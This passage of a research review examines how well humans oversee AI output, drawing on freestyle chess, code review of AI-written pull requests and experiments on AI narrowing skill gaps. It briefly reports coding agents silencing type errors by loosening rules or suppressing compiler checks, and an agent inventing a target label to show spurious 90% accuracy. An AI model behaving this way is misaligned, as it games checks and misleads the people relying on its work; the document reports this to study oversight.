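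After 18 of the 29 rounds of the 2014 Freestyle Battle, centaurs (humans playing with engines) led unaided engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. If the two sides had been equally strong, the wins would have split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time. The centaurs also played White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. With an equal share of White and Black, they would have scored about 54%, not 56%. One private engine on powerful hardware tied with the centaurs over 30 games.

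Nickel explains why the advantage was so small. People could choose a promising strategy, compare engines and exploit an opponent's weaknesses. But they used up time, made operating mistakes and interrupted analysis that an engine would have continued. Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins were with White, which suggests most of their advantage came from preparing openings.

Comparing engines can fail when several make the same error, because their agreement makes it look like a reliable judgement. In a 2014 game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen move, but several engines rated the position after it as level. He trusted them, exchanged pieces instead and reached an equal endgame. His opponent, William Fuller, had seen on another engine, Komodo, that the queen move was strong. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the move, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage.

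By 2017, it was hard to find any human advantage in the results. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gives performance ratings for a $20,000 tournament open to both centaurs and engines. Ozymandias, a pseudonymous participant, calculated them unofficially after adjusting results affected by accidents such as mouse slips. Among players with 20 games, the top two were listed as engines and the best centaur was third, 11 points behind the leader. Earlier in the tournament, 89% of games had ended in draws. In a later discussion, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought that centaurs played better but called the gap between the top two players, both centaurs, and the best engines negligible. Another participant warned that mouse slips and lost connections would dominate the results if players didn't avoid them.

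People have more time to contribute in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think about a move. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning a game in 2017 with an opening idea that engines had missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Edwards then won the 32nd world championship, but with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had twelve more wins than losses. By 2023, strong correspondence events regularly ended without a single win, which Edwards blames on powerful home computers and the neural-network engines of the previous two years.

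The rising number of draws makes it harder to tell how much people still contribute. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a person who slightly improves an engine's moves may not change the result. The human contribution to the quality of moves may therefore have shrunk less than the contribution to the score. But an improvement that doesn't change any outcome has little value to a player who wants to win, or to a hospital deciding whether to pay for review.

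### A game with dishonest advisers

Freestyle players could assume that their engines were designed to find good moves. In 2023, a few volunteers tried a game in which some of the advice was deliberately bad. *Deception Chess* (2023) describes the first game. Alex played against a computer while three stronger players gave Alex advice. One adviser was honest, and the other two were trying to make Alex lose. All four knew the setup, but Alex didn't know which adviser was honest.

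Alex won, but thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. Alex had focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and said this was much easier than thinking of good moves without help. The strategy also led Alex to reject a good simplifying move from the honest adviser because it looked too much like a trick.

Luck played a large part in Alex's win. The liar whom Alex trusted had planned to give good advice at first and betray Alex later, but the computer opponent played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. When the honest adviser recommended a queen move that was a mistake, the same liar talked Alex out of it by inventing a danger to the queen that turned out to be real. The organiser held only one more game, which a beginner lost. Two games are too few to show whether weak reviewers can cope with dishonest advice, though the first does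 show that a good result can hide a reviewer's misplaced trust. Researchers have studied related questions more rigorously in debate experiments.

### What carries over to other kinds of review

Chess is good evidence that a reviewer can improve a tool's output without being better than the tool. The amateurs on the ZackS team would have lost to any of their engines, yet they finished ahead of entrants that relied on a computer alone. But they did much more than approve or reject a single recommendation. They compared several engines, explored what would happen after each move and had spent years learning where engines go wrong. A junior doctor who has a minute to sign off a single AI reading can't compare tools or explore alternatives, and hasn't had years to learn where the AI goes wrong.

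The rules of chess also make checking unusually easy. A player can try a move on a second board, let the engine continue and take the moves back if it goes badly. Every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw that even a beginner can recognise. A doctor can't test a diagnosis this way, because a second AI can only offer another opinion on the scan. Every game also gives players feedback of a kind that many reviewers don't get.

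In other respects, evidence from chess underestimates what people can contribute elsewhere. The player and the engine both see the whole board, whereas a doctor may know a relevant fact that the AI wasn't given, such as a patient's refusal of blood transfusions. Chess also has a fixed goal, but in radiology someone has to decide how bad a missed fracture is compared with a false alarm.

Skill at a task and skill at using an AI for it can be different things, and this is the finding most likely to apply outside chess. Krakowski and colleagues found no relationship between players' chess ratings and their skill in centaur games, where players use engines, although this is only weak evidence that no relationship exists. Yu and colleagues' chest X-ray results also suggest that the two skills can differ. A department should therefore test its junior doctors with the AI as well as without it, just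 as Krakowski and colleagues rated centaurs on their centaur games.

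## Reviewing AI-written code with junior and senior engineers

Code is easier to check than a scan, because an engineer can run it and see what happens, but harder to check than a chess move. A program can work on every example the team tries and still fail on unusual input, expose private data or be very hard to change later. Software teams therefore have people read new code before release. AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code to read, and some of that code now comes from engineers who couldn't have written it themselves.

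### How code review works

An engineer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove and explains why. Automated tests run the changed program on examples with known answers. One or more colleagues then read the change, comment on anything that looks wrong and may ask for revisions. Once a reviewer approves the change, someone merges it into the shared code, and the team later releases it to users. If it causes trouble, the team can revert (undo) it with another pull request.

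Reviewers look for more than bugs. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Beller and colleagues in which only 15% of the changes made in review affected what the program did. Most of the others made the code easier to understand or maintain. But review does seem to prevent some bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that greater participation in review is associated with fewer defects after release.

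False overrides probably do less harm here than in radiology, because a code reviewer usually asks the author for a change instead of making it. The author can object, and a change that breaks something may fail the tests, so a mistaken request is more likely to waste time than to add a bug. The greater danger is that a reviewer who can't follow the code approves it anyway.

Software companies and most of the research on them use "junior" and "senior" as job titles, not as measures of how accurate an engineer is compared with the AI.

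### Why judging code has become the scarce work

Before AI coding tools, an engineer who submitted a pull request had usually written every line and could explain it. Writing was also slow, which limited how much reviewers had to read. With an AI agent, a junior engineer can describe a feature, receive several hundred lines that pass the tests, and submit them without knowing whether the design is sound. The code may well be better than what the junior would have written alone. But engineers used to check their own code before a reviewer saw it, and a junior who doesn't understand the code can't do that, so the reviewer may be the first person to understand it.

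In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), an interview study, one senior engineer gave the example of asking an agent to fix a type error, which occurs when code receives the wrong kind of data. The agent may loosen the rule about what data the code accepts, or tell the compiler to ignore the problem. The error message disappears, and a novice might accept the result. Another senior engineer worried that AI can produce so much code that exhausted reviewers no longer take it all in.

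Reviewers say they have adjusted how they review AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported trusting AI-authored pull requests less at first than human ones. They also reported giving more weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the AI than to the usual information about an author. Considering the prompter's expertise makes sense if it indicates whether anyone competent has already looked at the code. But the survey relied on self-reports, and reviewers with a long queue may behave differently.

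### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Amazon says this is false.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior vice president Dave Treadwell emailed staff to say a weekly meeting would partly deal with new guardrails on AI. One guardrail would require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

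An internal document for the meeting at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the document, reported that the reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site.

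In its public statement, Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI, and says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

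The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the sign-off rule as fact, even though accounts of it conflict. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but this is only a guess. Neither side has given figures on whether senior sign-off reduced incidents, so the episode isn't evidence that such a rule works.

If Amazon's account is right, a rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed the one incident that involved AI. The engineer acted on bad advice, and a reviewer who saw only the resulting change might not have known where the advice came from. A reviewer who knew the wiki was out of date could have caught the mistake, but a senior engineer on another team might not have known that.

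### What happened to review when output doubled

A sign-off rule also assumes that reviewers have time to read what they sign. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

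| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

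The percentages understate how much more code went through with little human attention. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. Of these, the number that no human reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a close reading that found nothing wrong, but it would be surprising if all the extra ones did.

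After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision than the same author's other pull requests in the same month. They attracted about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think this reflects more engagement by reviewers rather than more rework by authors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a different result from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Both comparisons could be misleading if engineers give AI different kinds of work than they do themselves.

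Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the revert rate doesn't include bugs that nobody has found, or bugs that engineers fix with a new change instead of undoing the original.

Less reassuringly, the researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no records showing whether the fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review article, describes data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than individual productivity.

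The company was unusually keen on AI, and the tools caused only part of the doubling. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. This effect did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers, so a company can't assume that the extra code will come mainly from people who know how to check it. The comparison covers only the engineers who wrote the code and doesn't show whether senior reviewers caught more mistakes than junior ones.

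Many open-source projects may have even less human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

### Finishing the work without understanding it

If reviewers are short of time, the author's own check of the code matters more. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent on a data-science task. Five were data scientists, and the others were software engineers, designers and product managers. The researchers classed eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on self-rated experience and skill.

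The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left. The instructions mentioned this, yet an agent that received only the instructions tended to make up a label for who had left from some of the variables, then "predict" that label from the same variables. The model's accuracy would be 90% or more, which was meaningless because the model was only recovering the rule the agent had used to create the label.

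Experts more often broke the task into parts, explored the data and told the agent which method to use. Novices more often pasted in the whole task, let the agent decide and skimmed the result. One participant refused to let the agent build anything. The others reviewed its work in three ways:

| How they reviewed | People | Experts among them | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
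| Skimmed the result | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Criticised and redirected its work | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

Completeness measures how much of the required work was done, and validity measures whether the analysis was sound. The people who reviewed most critically completed the least of the required work.

There was a similar trade-off between understanding and completion. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how their model worked and whether the data recorded who had left. The seven people who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, while the other eleven with usable scores had completed 76%. Two designers finished the whole task but scored zero on understanding, while one expert data scientist understood everything but completed an eighth of the task.

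The short time limit probably made this trade-off worse. The company had used the same task to assess job applicants, who had several days and no AI. With that much time, an expert might both finish the work and understand it. But a company that judges engineers by merged pull requests also puts them under time pressure, and the designers who finished everything would look like its best performers.

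Expertise didn't reliably protect people from the flaw. Of the fifteen participants who built a model, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices built one with the flaw, and none of those eleven noticed it. If one more expert had missed it, the experts would have done worse than the novices. Experts understood their work better on average (51%, compared with 22%), but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading what they produced.

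The participants also looked for errors in a finished analysis without AI help. Most noticed problems that were plain from the text. For example, 70% objected that the analysis left out people who hadn't adopted the tool it was about. But nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean even though the actual correlation was practically zero, an error they could catch only by comparing the text with the numbers. A code reviewer who reads the AI's summary of a change but not the code itself could miss errors in the same way.

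This small study examined data analysis, not code review, and Ma and colleagues describe the results as hypotheses for larger studies to test. It does give a plausible reason to be careful with finished-looking work by novices, because the completeness of the work was a poor guide to whether its author could defend it.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known experiments on AI and senior engineers measured speed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the first in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) explains that they worked on real tasks from projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers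 thought AI had made them about 20% faster, as Ma and colleagues note, so experienced people can misjudge even whether a tool saves them time.

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
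| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The newer results suggest that AI had started to save time, but neither is statistically significant. (*Vibe Coding* describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, which doesn't match METR's own figures.) Some developers refused to take part in the second trial because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. This problem will affect any similar experiment. The tasks held back were probably the ones where AI helped most. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

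In a later survey on AI use by METR (2026), respondents estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the gap between perceived and actual speed in the first trial.

None of this shows how well senior engineers catch an AI's mistakes. The trials had no junior group for comparison, and they measured how long tasks took, so a developer who saved an hour by overlooking a subtle bug would count as faster.

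### Who catches more bugs?

Researchers could test whether senior engineers review AI-written code better than junior engineers by giving both groups the same changes, some with known bugs. They would then count the bugs each group catches and the correct code each group wrongly rejects. Two recent experiments had most of what this test requires but measured something else.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers, from entry level to principal, to review four pieces of code, three of which contained seeded bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the author appeared to be an entry-level or a principal engineer, and whether the author had used AI. They recorded the reviewers' ratings and the number of comments, but not whether the comments identified the bugs. The three pieces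 with seeded bugs came from older studies of code review, and the one AI-generated piece had none.

Reviewers rated identical code slightly lower when they thought a junior engineer had written it, and the difference was statistically significant. The AI label made no detectable difference. Reviewers of all ranks marked down the supposed juniors' code to a similar extent, but they didn't leave more comments on it. If a company tells reviewers to be stricter with juniors' AI-assisted work, they may therefore judge the code more harshly without inspecting it more closely.

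Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults. Humans had written all the code, but participants looked at it for longer when a label said that AI had generated it, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eye movements didn't suggest a more thorough inspection. The researchers deliberately didn't score how many faults people found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra attention helped. It might have, because in an earlier study they mention, by Chandrika and colleagues, people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs.

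*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people about how they build software with AI. About 45% of the professional developers said they always checked the code before using it, a higher share than among novices or people with no programming background. But once the researchers accounted for how much people used AI and how much they coded without it, experience group no longer predicted how often people said they checked. People who did more coding without AI reported checking more. According to the paper, no study had directly measured how the gap between people's confidence and the quality of their AI-assisted code varies with experience.

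The best AI reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only later. We can't tell from these figures whether the AI is better than a junior or senior engineer, because human reviewers had, by definition, caught all the bugs in the first set and missed all those in the second.

However, the same method could help a software team test its own engineers. Yang and colleagues searched projects' histories for confirmed and fixed bugs, and traced them to the pull requests that introduced them. A team could use this method to find AI-written changes that introduced bugs, mix them with AI-written changes that have caused no trouble, and give them all to junior and senior engineers who haven't seen them before. The test should include bugs that reviewers originally caught as well as those they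 missed, so that it isn't much harder than the team's normal work.

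## Whether AI assistance narrows or widens the gap between novices and experts

Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* describes a popular view of AI as the "great equalizer", which helps less skilled workers most and leaves the performance of the best roughly unchanged. Good experiments support this view, but most measured finished work, so they provide much less evidence about how well people catch the AI's errors or what they can do without it.

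### Three different gaps

Working alone, the radiology department's senior doctors are right on 92% of scans and its juniors on 75%, a gap of 17 points. When they review readings from the AI, which is right on 85% of scans, the seniors reach about 93% and the juniors 81%, at the correction and false override rates assumed earlier. The gap in finished readings narrows to about 12 points.

The gap in catching errors is much wider. On the scans that the AI gets wrong, the seniors correct 70% and the juniors 30%, a gap of 40 points. On the scans that the AI gets right, the seniors leave 97% alone and the juniors 90%, a gap of only 7. Weighting these gaps by the AI's accuracy gives the overall figure:

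0.85 × 7 + 0.15 × 40 ≈ 12

Half of the remaining gap comes from the 15% of scans on which the AI is wrong.

This doesn't prove that the AI made the juniors worse at reading those scans, because we don't know how they would have read them alone. If the AI's errors were unrelated to the doctors' errors, the unaided gap on those scans would also be 17 points, and assistance would have more than doubled it. But if the AI tends to fail on scans that are especially hard for juniors, much of the gap would have existed without the AI.

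The gap in unaided skill also matters if the AI breaks down. It is 17 points when the AI is introduced. It could later shrink if the juniors learn from the AI's readings, or grow if they stop practising, but the juniors' 81% score with AI would not show either change.

### Experiments in which finished work became more equal

The best-known evidence that AI assistance narrows the gap comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 support workers at a large software company as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies to customers. On average, the assistant increased the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15%. The fifth of workers with the weakest previous performance improved by 36%, while the top fifth didn't improve. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as workers without it did after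 more than six.

The researchers think the AI had learned what the best workers say and passed it on to the others. This would explain why the best workers gained so little, since the AI was suggesting methods they already used. The best workers' resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly, perhaps because the suggestions distracted them or tempted them to take the quicker option. Yet they followed more suggestions over time, so skill at the job didn't fully protect them from unhelpful advice.

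Managers at that company decided who got the assistant first, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised experiment. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Alibaba ran in early 2024 with 5,940 customer-service workers, all in their first year. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

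| Workers, by previous customer rating | Effect of access on customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | Not significant |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 |

The gap in ratings narrowed partly because the best workers got worse. Using the assistant seems to have disrupted how they handled several customers at once, as they spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because they didn't randomise how workers divided their attention. Blind trust in the AI is an unlikely explanation, since the best workers used its suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth.

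The assistant also improved customers' satisfaction more than it helped solve their problems. For workers in the lower four groups, it had no significant effect on the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. For workers in the top fifth, that share rose by 0.9 percentage points. A manager who looked only at ratings would conclude that the weakest workers had become much better at the job, when they may mainly have become faster and more pleasant to deal with.

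The exact sizes of these effects also call for some caution. If the insignificant effect counts as zero, the five effects average about 0.16 points, but the overall effect was only 0.04. The lowest fifth presumably had much less weight in the overall figure, perhaps because they had fewer rated chats. If so, their skill was poorly measured, since a handful of ratings is not a reliable guide to skill.

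ChatGPT narrowed the gap in an experiment on professional writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each in early 2023, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second task. Access cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. People's scores on the first task predicted their scores on the second less well with ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.14) than without it (0.41).

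A third of the people with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its text unedited, and most of those who edited it spent less than two minutes doing so. Their work scored no higher on average than ChatGPT's raw output. The gap seems to have closed largely because so many people submitted text that ChatGPT had written. The tasks also didn't require precise factual accuracy, so people had little reason to look for errors. The experiment is good evidence that AI assistance can make the quality of finished work more equal, but it hardly tests how well people review AI output.

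*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises similar results from consulting and programming. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants AI for tasks within its abilities, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the AI could make consultants' work worse on tasks outside its abilities. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, with larger gains for less experienced developers. However, developers may complete tasks incorrectly or without understanding their own work.

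Most of these experiments used models now several years old. Cruces and colleagues ran theirs in late 2025 with GPT-4.1, which is newer but well behind the best models of 2026. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, people with more formal education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, both groups improved and the gap fell to 0.14.

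Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't (by 0.17 standard deviations), but were still 0.20 behind the more educated people. That gap can't be compared with the earlier 0.55 to see how much of the narrowing lasted, because the follow-up was a different test. The reported gains imply a gap of at most about 0.37 on the follow-up among people who had never had the AI. So earlier AI use probably narrowed the gap in unaided work, but by much less than having the AI narrowed the gap in finished work.

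The follow-up came minutes after the task, so it can't show the effects of months of reliance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some longer-term evidence from outages of the support assistant. During the outages, workers who had used it still solved more problems per hour than they had before they got it, especially if they had used it for longer. That is encouraging, but learning to answer common customer questions may be easier than learning to read scans.

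### Experiments in which stronger people gained more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern in a five-month experiment that gave a GPT-4-powered business adviser to a random subset of 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The journal version reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

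The difference seemed to come from which advice each group of owners chose to act on, rather than from their questions or the AI's answers. An assistant might suggest that a shop owner cut prices, advertise or stock something new. Each is sensible for some shops, but the owner has to know which suits theirs. A shop owner who did everything the AI suggested could lose money, whereas a writer in Noy and Zhang's experiment could do well by submitting whatever ChatGPT produced.

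The evidence from programming is mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of more than 160,000 developers by Daniotti and colleagues, which found that experienced developers gained most and early-career developers gained little. This contradicts Cui's experiments, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers at the company they studied. The tools also changed between these studies. Developers have more to judge when an assistant writes a whole feature than when it completes a line of code, so experience may matter more with newer tools, but this is speculation.

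Two other studies that Cruces and colleagues mention are less relevant than they first appear. Roldan found that AI helped stronger participants more in a university debating competition, but debating is very different from checking an answer. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the gap in coding activity grew in favour of experienced developers after Italy banned ChatGPT, which suggests that AI had been narrowing the gap.

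A 2024 paper on materials science, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", should no longer count as evidence. People often cited it to show that AI helps the best scientists most. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or results and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists named in the paper's acknowledgments, also said that nobody should rely on its findings.

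### Ability and calibration can pull in opposite directions

People who are often wrong have more to gain from a good AI, but only if they accept its answer when it is more likely to be right than their own. Overconfident people may refuse. Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested whether this helps explain who benefits in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024).

In one study, 732 people looked at 160 photographs and estimated how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that the person in each was over 21. About two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, so nearly all the participants were the equivalent of junior reviewers. The researchers told those who saw the estimates that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

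An answer of 80% counted as a judgement of "over 21" with 80% confidence, and an answer of 30% as "under 21" with 70% confidence. Ability was the share of judgements that were right, and the calibration score was

−|average confidence − share right|

A perfectly calibrated person scores zero. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right on only 65% of the photographs scores −15. Caplin and colleagues measured both traits on photographs that people judged without AI, then compared the accuracy of people with and without the AI on the remaining photographs.

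AI assistance raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5% to 72.4%. People who were one standard deviation better at the task gained 2.2 points less than others who were equally well calibrated. Better calibration increased the gain by 1.4 points per standard deviation when ability was held equal.

People who were bad at the task also tended to be badly calibrated, which partly offset their larger gain from AI assistance. A person one standard deviation below average in both ability and calibration would gain only about 0.8 points more than the average person. If their calibration were about 1.6 standard deviations below average, that extra gain would disappear.

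Confidence also affected which mistakes people made. More confident people did relatively badly when the AI was right, and less confident people did relatively badly when it was wrong. In the break-even condition, overconfidence tends to raise the false override rate *u*, while underconfidence tends to lower the correction rate *r*. Two juniors who are equally accurate alone could therefore differ with the AI, with one overriding too many of its correct answers and the other missing too many of its errors.

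The AI cut the predicted gap between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. Caplin and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the gap would have fallen to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, but nobody received calibration training. Even with AI, 68% of people did worse than they would have by copying it every time.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the original study, looked for the same pattern among professionals. The paper reanalysed the chest X-ray experiment that Yu and colleagues had used, this time with all 227 radiologists in the public data. On average, AI raised their accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%.

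The table combines the two studies' coefficients to estimate how many points different people gain. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| Ability | Calibration | Judging ages from photographs | Reading chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Low | Low | +7.0 | +0.7 |
| High | High | +5.4 | +0.3 |
| High | Low | +2.7 | −0.7 |

Martin's result could help explain why Yu and colleagues found that unaided accuracy poorly predicted who benefits. On its own, lower accuracy had only a borderline association with larger gains (p = 0.052). When Martin compared radiologists with similar calibration, the association roughly doubled and became clearly significant. The pattern also held among the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without AI, a cleaner comparison.

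The evidence about calibration is still fragile. In a subset of 140 radiologists that may match the sample Yu and colleagues used, neither ability nor calibration was significantly associated with the gain. Errors can also cancel out in the calibration score, so someone who is overconfident on half the cases and underconfident on the other half can score perfectly. When Martin used a measure that compares confidence with accuracy separately at ten levels of confidence, calibration was no longer significantly associated with the gain.

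Both studies also measured a trait that people already had, so calibration may not have caused the larger gains. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer to testing this, because the researchers tried to improve people's calibration. It reports that this improved final accuracy and made people less likely to reject good advice, but not less likely to accept bad advice. Knowing your own limits helps you decide when to defer, but doesn't show you when a confident AI is mistaken. In the study, calibrated people made more errors than others when the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right.

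AI may also make people worse at judging their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their performance by about 4 points. A junior doctor who judged their own accuracy well in a test without AI might therefore become overconfident after a few months of signing off the AI's readings.

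In the quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, the more skilled players were better calibrated, with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22% for the less skilled. Despite this, a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using AI, and middling teams, rather than the strongest ones, had the best balance between ignoring good advice and following bad advice.

Strong teams were especially likely to stick with a wrong answer when one of their two AI systems agreed with it and the other had the right answer. Across all teams, they kept the wrong answer in about 20 of 31 such cases. The tournament, with only 23 players in nine teams, was too small to establish how skill and calibration interact. But the results suggest that a person can judge their overall accuracy well and still be too attached to a particular answer.

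### What predicts narrowing or widening

The AI's accuracy relative to the people using it makes a large difference. The table shows what would happen in the radiology department if the AI's accuracy changed but the doctors' correction and false override rates stayed the same.

| AI's accuracy | Junior with AI | Senior with AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 86% | 20 points |
| 70% | 72% | 89% | 17 points |
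| 85% | 81% | 93% | 12 points |
| 95% | 87% | 96% | 9 points |

Without AI, the gap is 17 points, so an AI that is less than about 70% accurate would widen it. Juniors and seniors would both do worse than they do alone, but juniors would lose more because they let more of the AI's errors through. Real doctors would probably learn to distrust an AI this inaccurate, so 70% isn't a general threshold. Still, the calculation shows that the AI's accuracy can determine whether the gap between the same reviewers narrows or widens.

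AI's effect on the gap also depends on whether people can check the answer. If a program either runs or crashes, a novice can discard a bad suggestion about as easily as an expert. The Kenyan business owners had no such test, since a price cut may take months to show results and sales can change for many other reasons. The writing experiment is a partial exception. A press release has no single right answer, but ChatGPT's first draft was usually good enough to submit, so it hardly mattered that people didn't check it.

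The gap also depends on whether the AI or the user makes the choices. When an AI gives one good suggestion, the people who accept it get more similar results. If people must choose among several suggestions, or decide which problem to ask about, differences in their judgement matter again.

Judging an AI's work may be a different skill from doing the job, as freestyle chess suggests. If the best radiologists are also the best at spotting an AI's mistakes, they will keep more of their advantage than strong chess players did. People may also learn this skill fairly quickly. In an education experiment, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that light training in working with AI made results more equal without lowering the average.

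In a radiology department where doctors sign off on an AI's diagnoses, the AI is more accurate than the juniors, so using it brings their finished readings closer to those of seniors. But a junior usually can't check a diagnosis on the spot and has to decide alone whether to overrule it, so the gap remains wide on scans the AI gets wrong.

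## Deciding who reviews which cases

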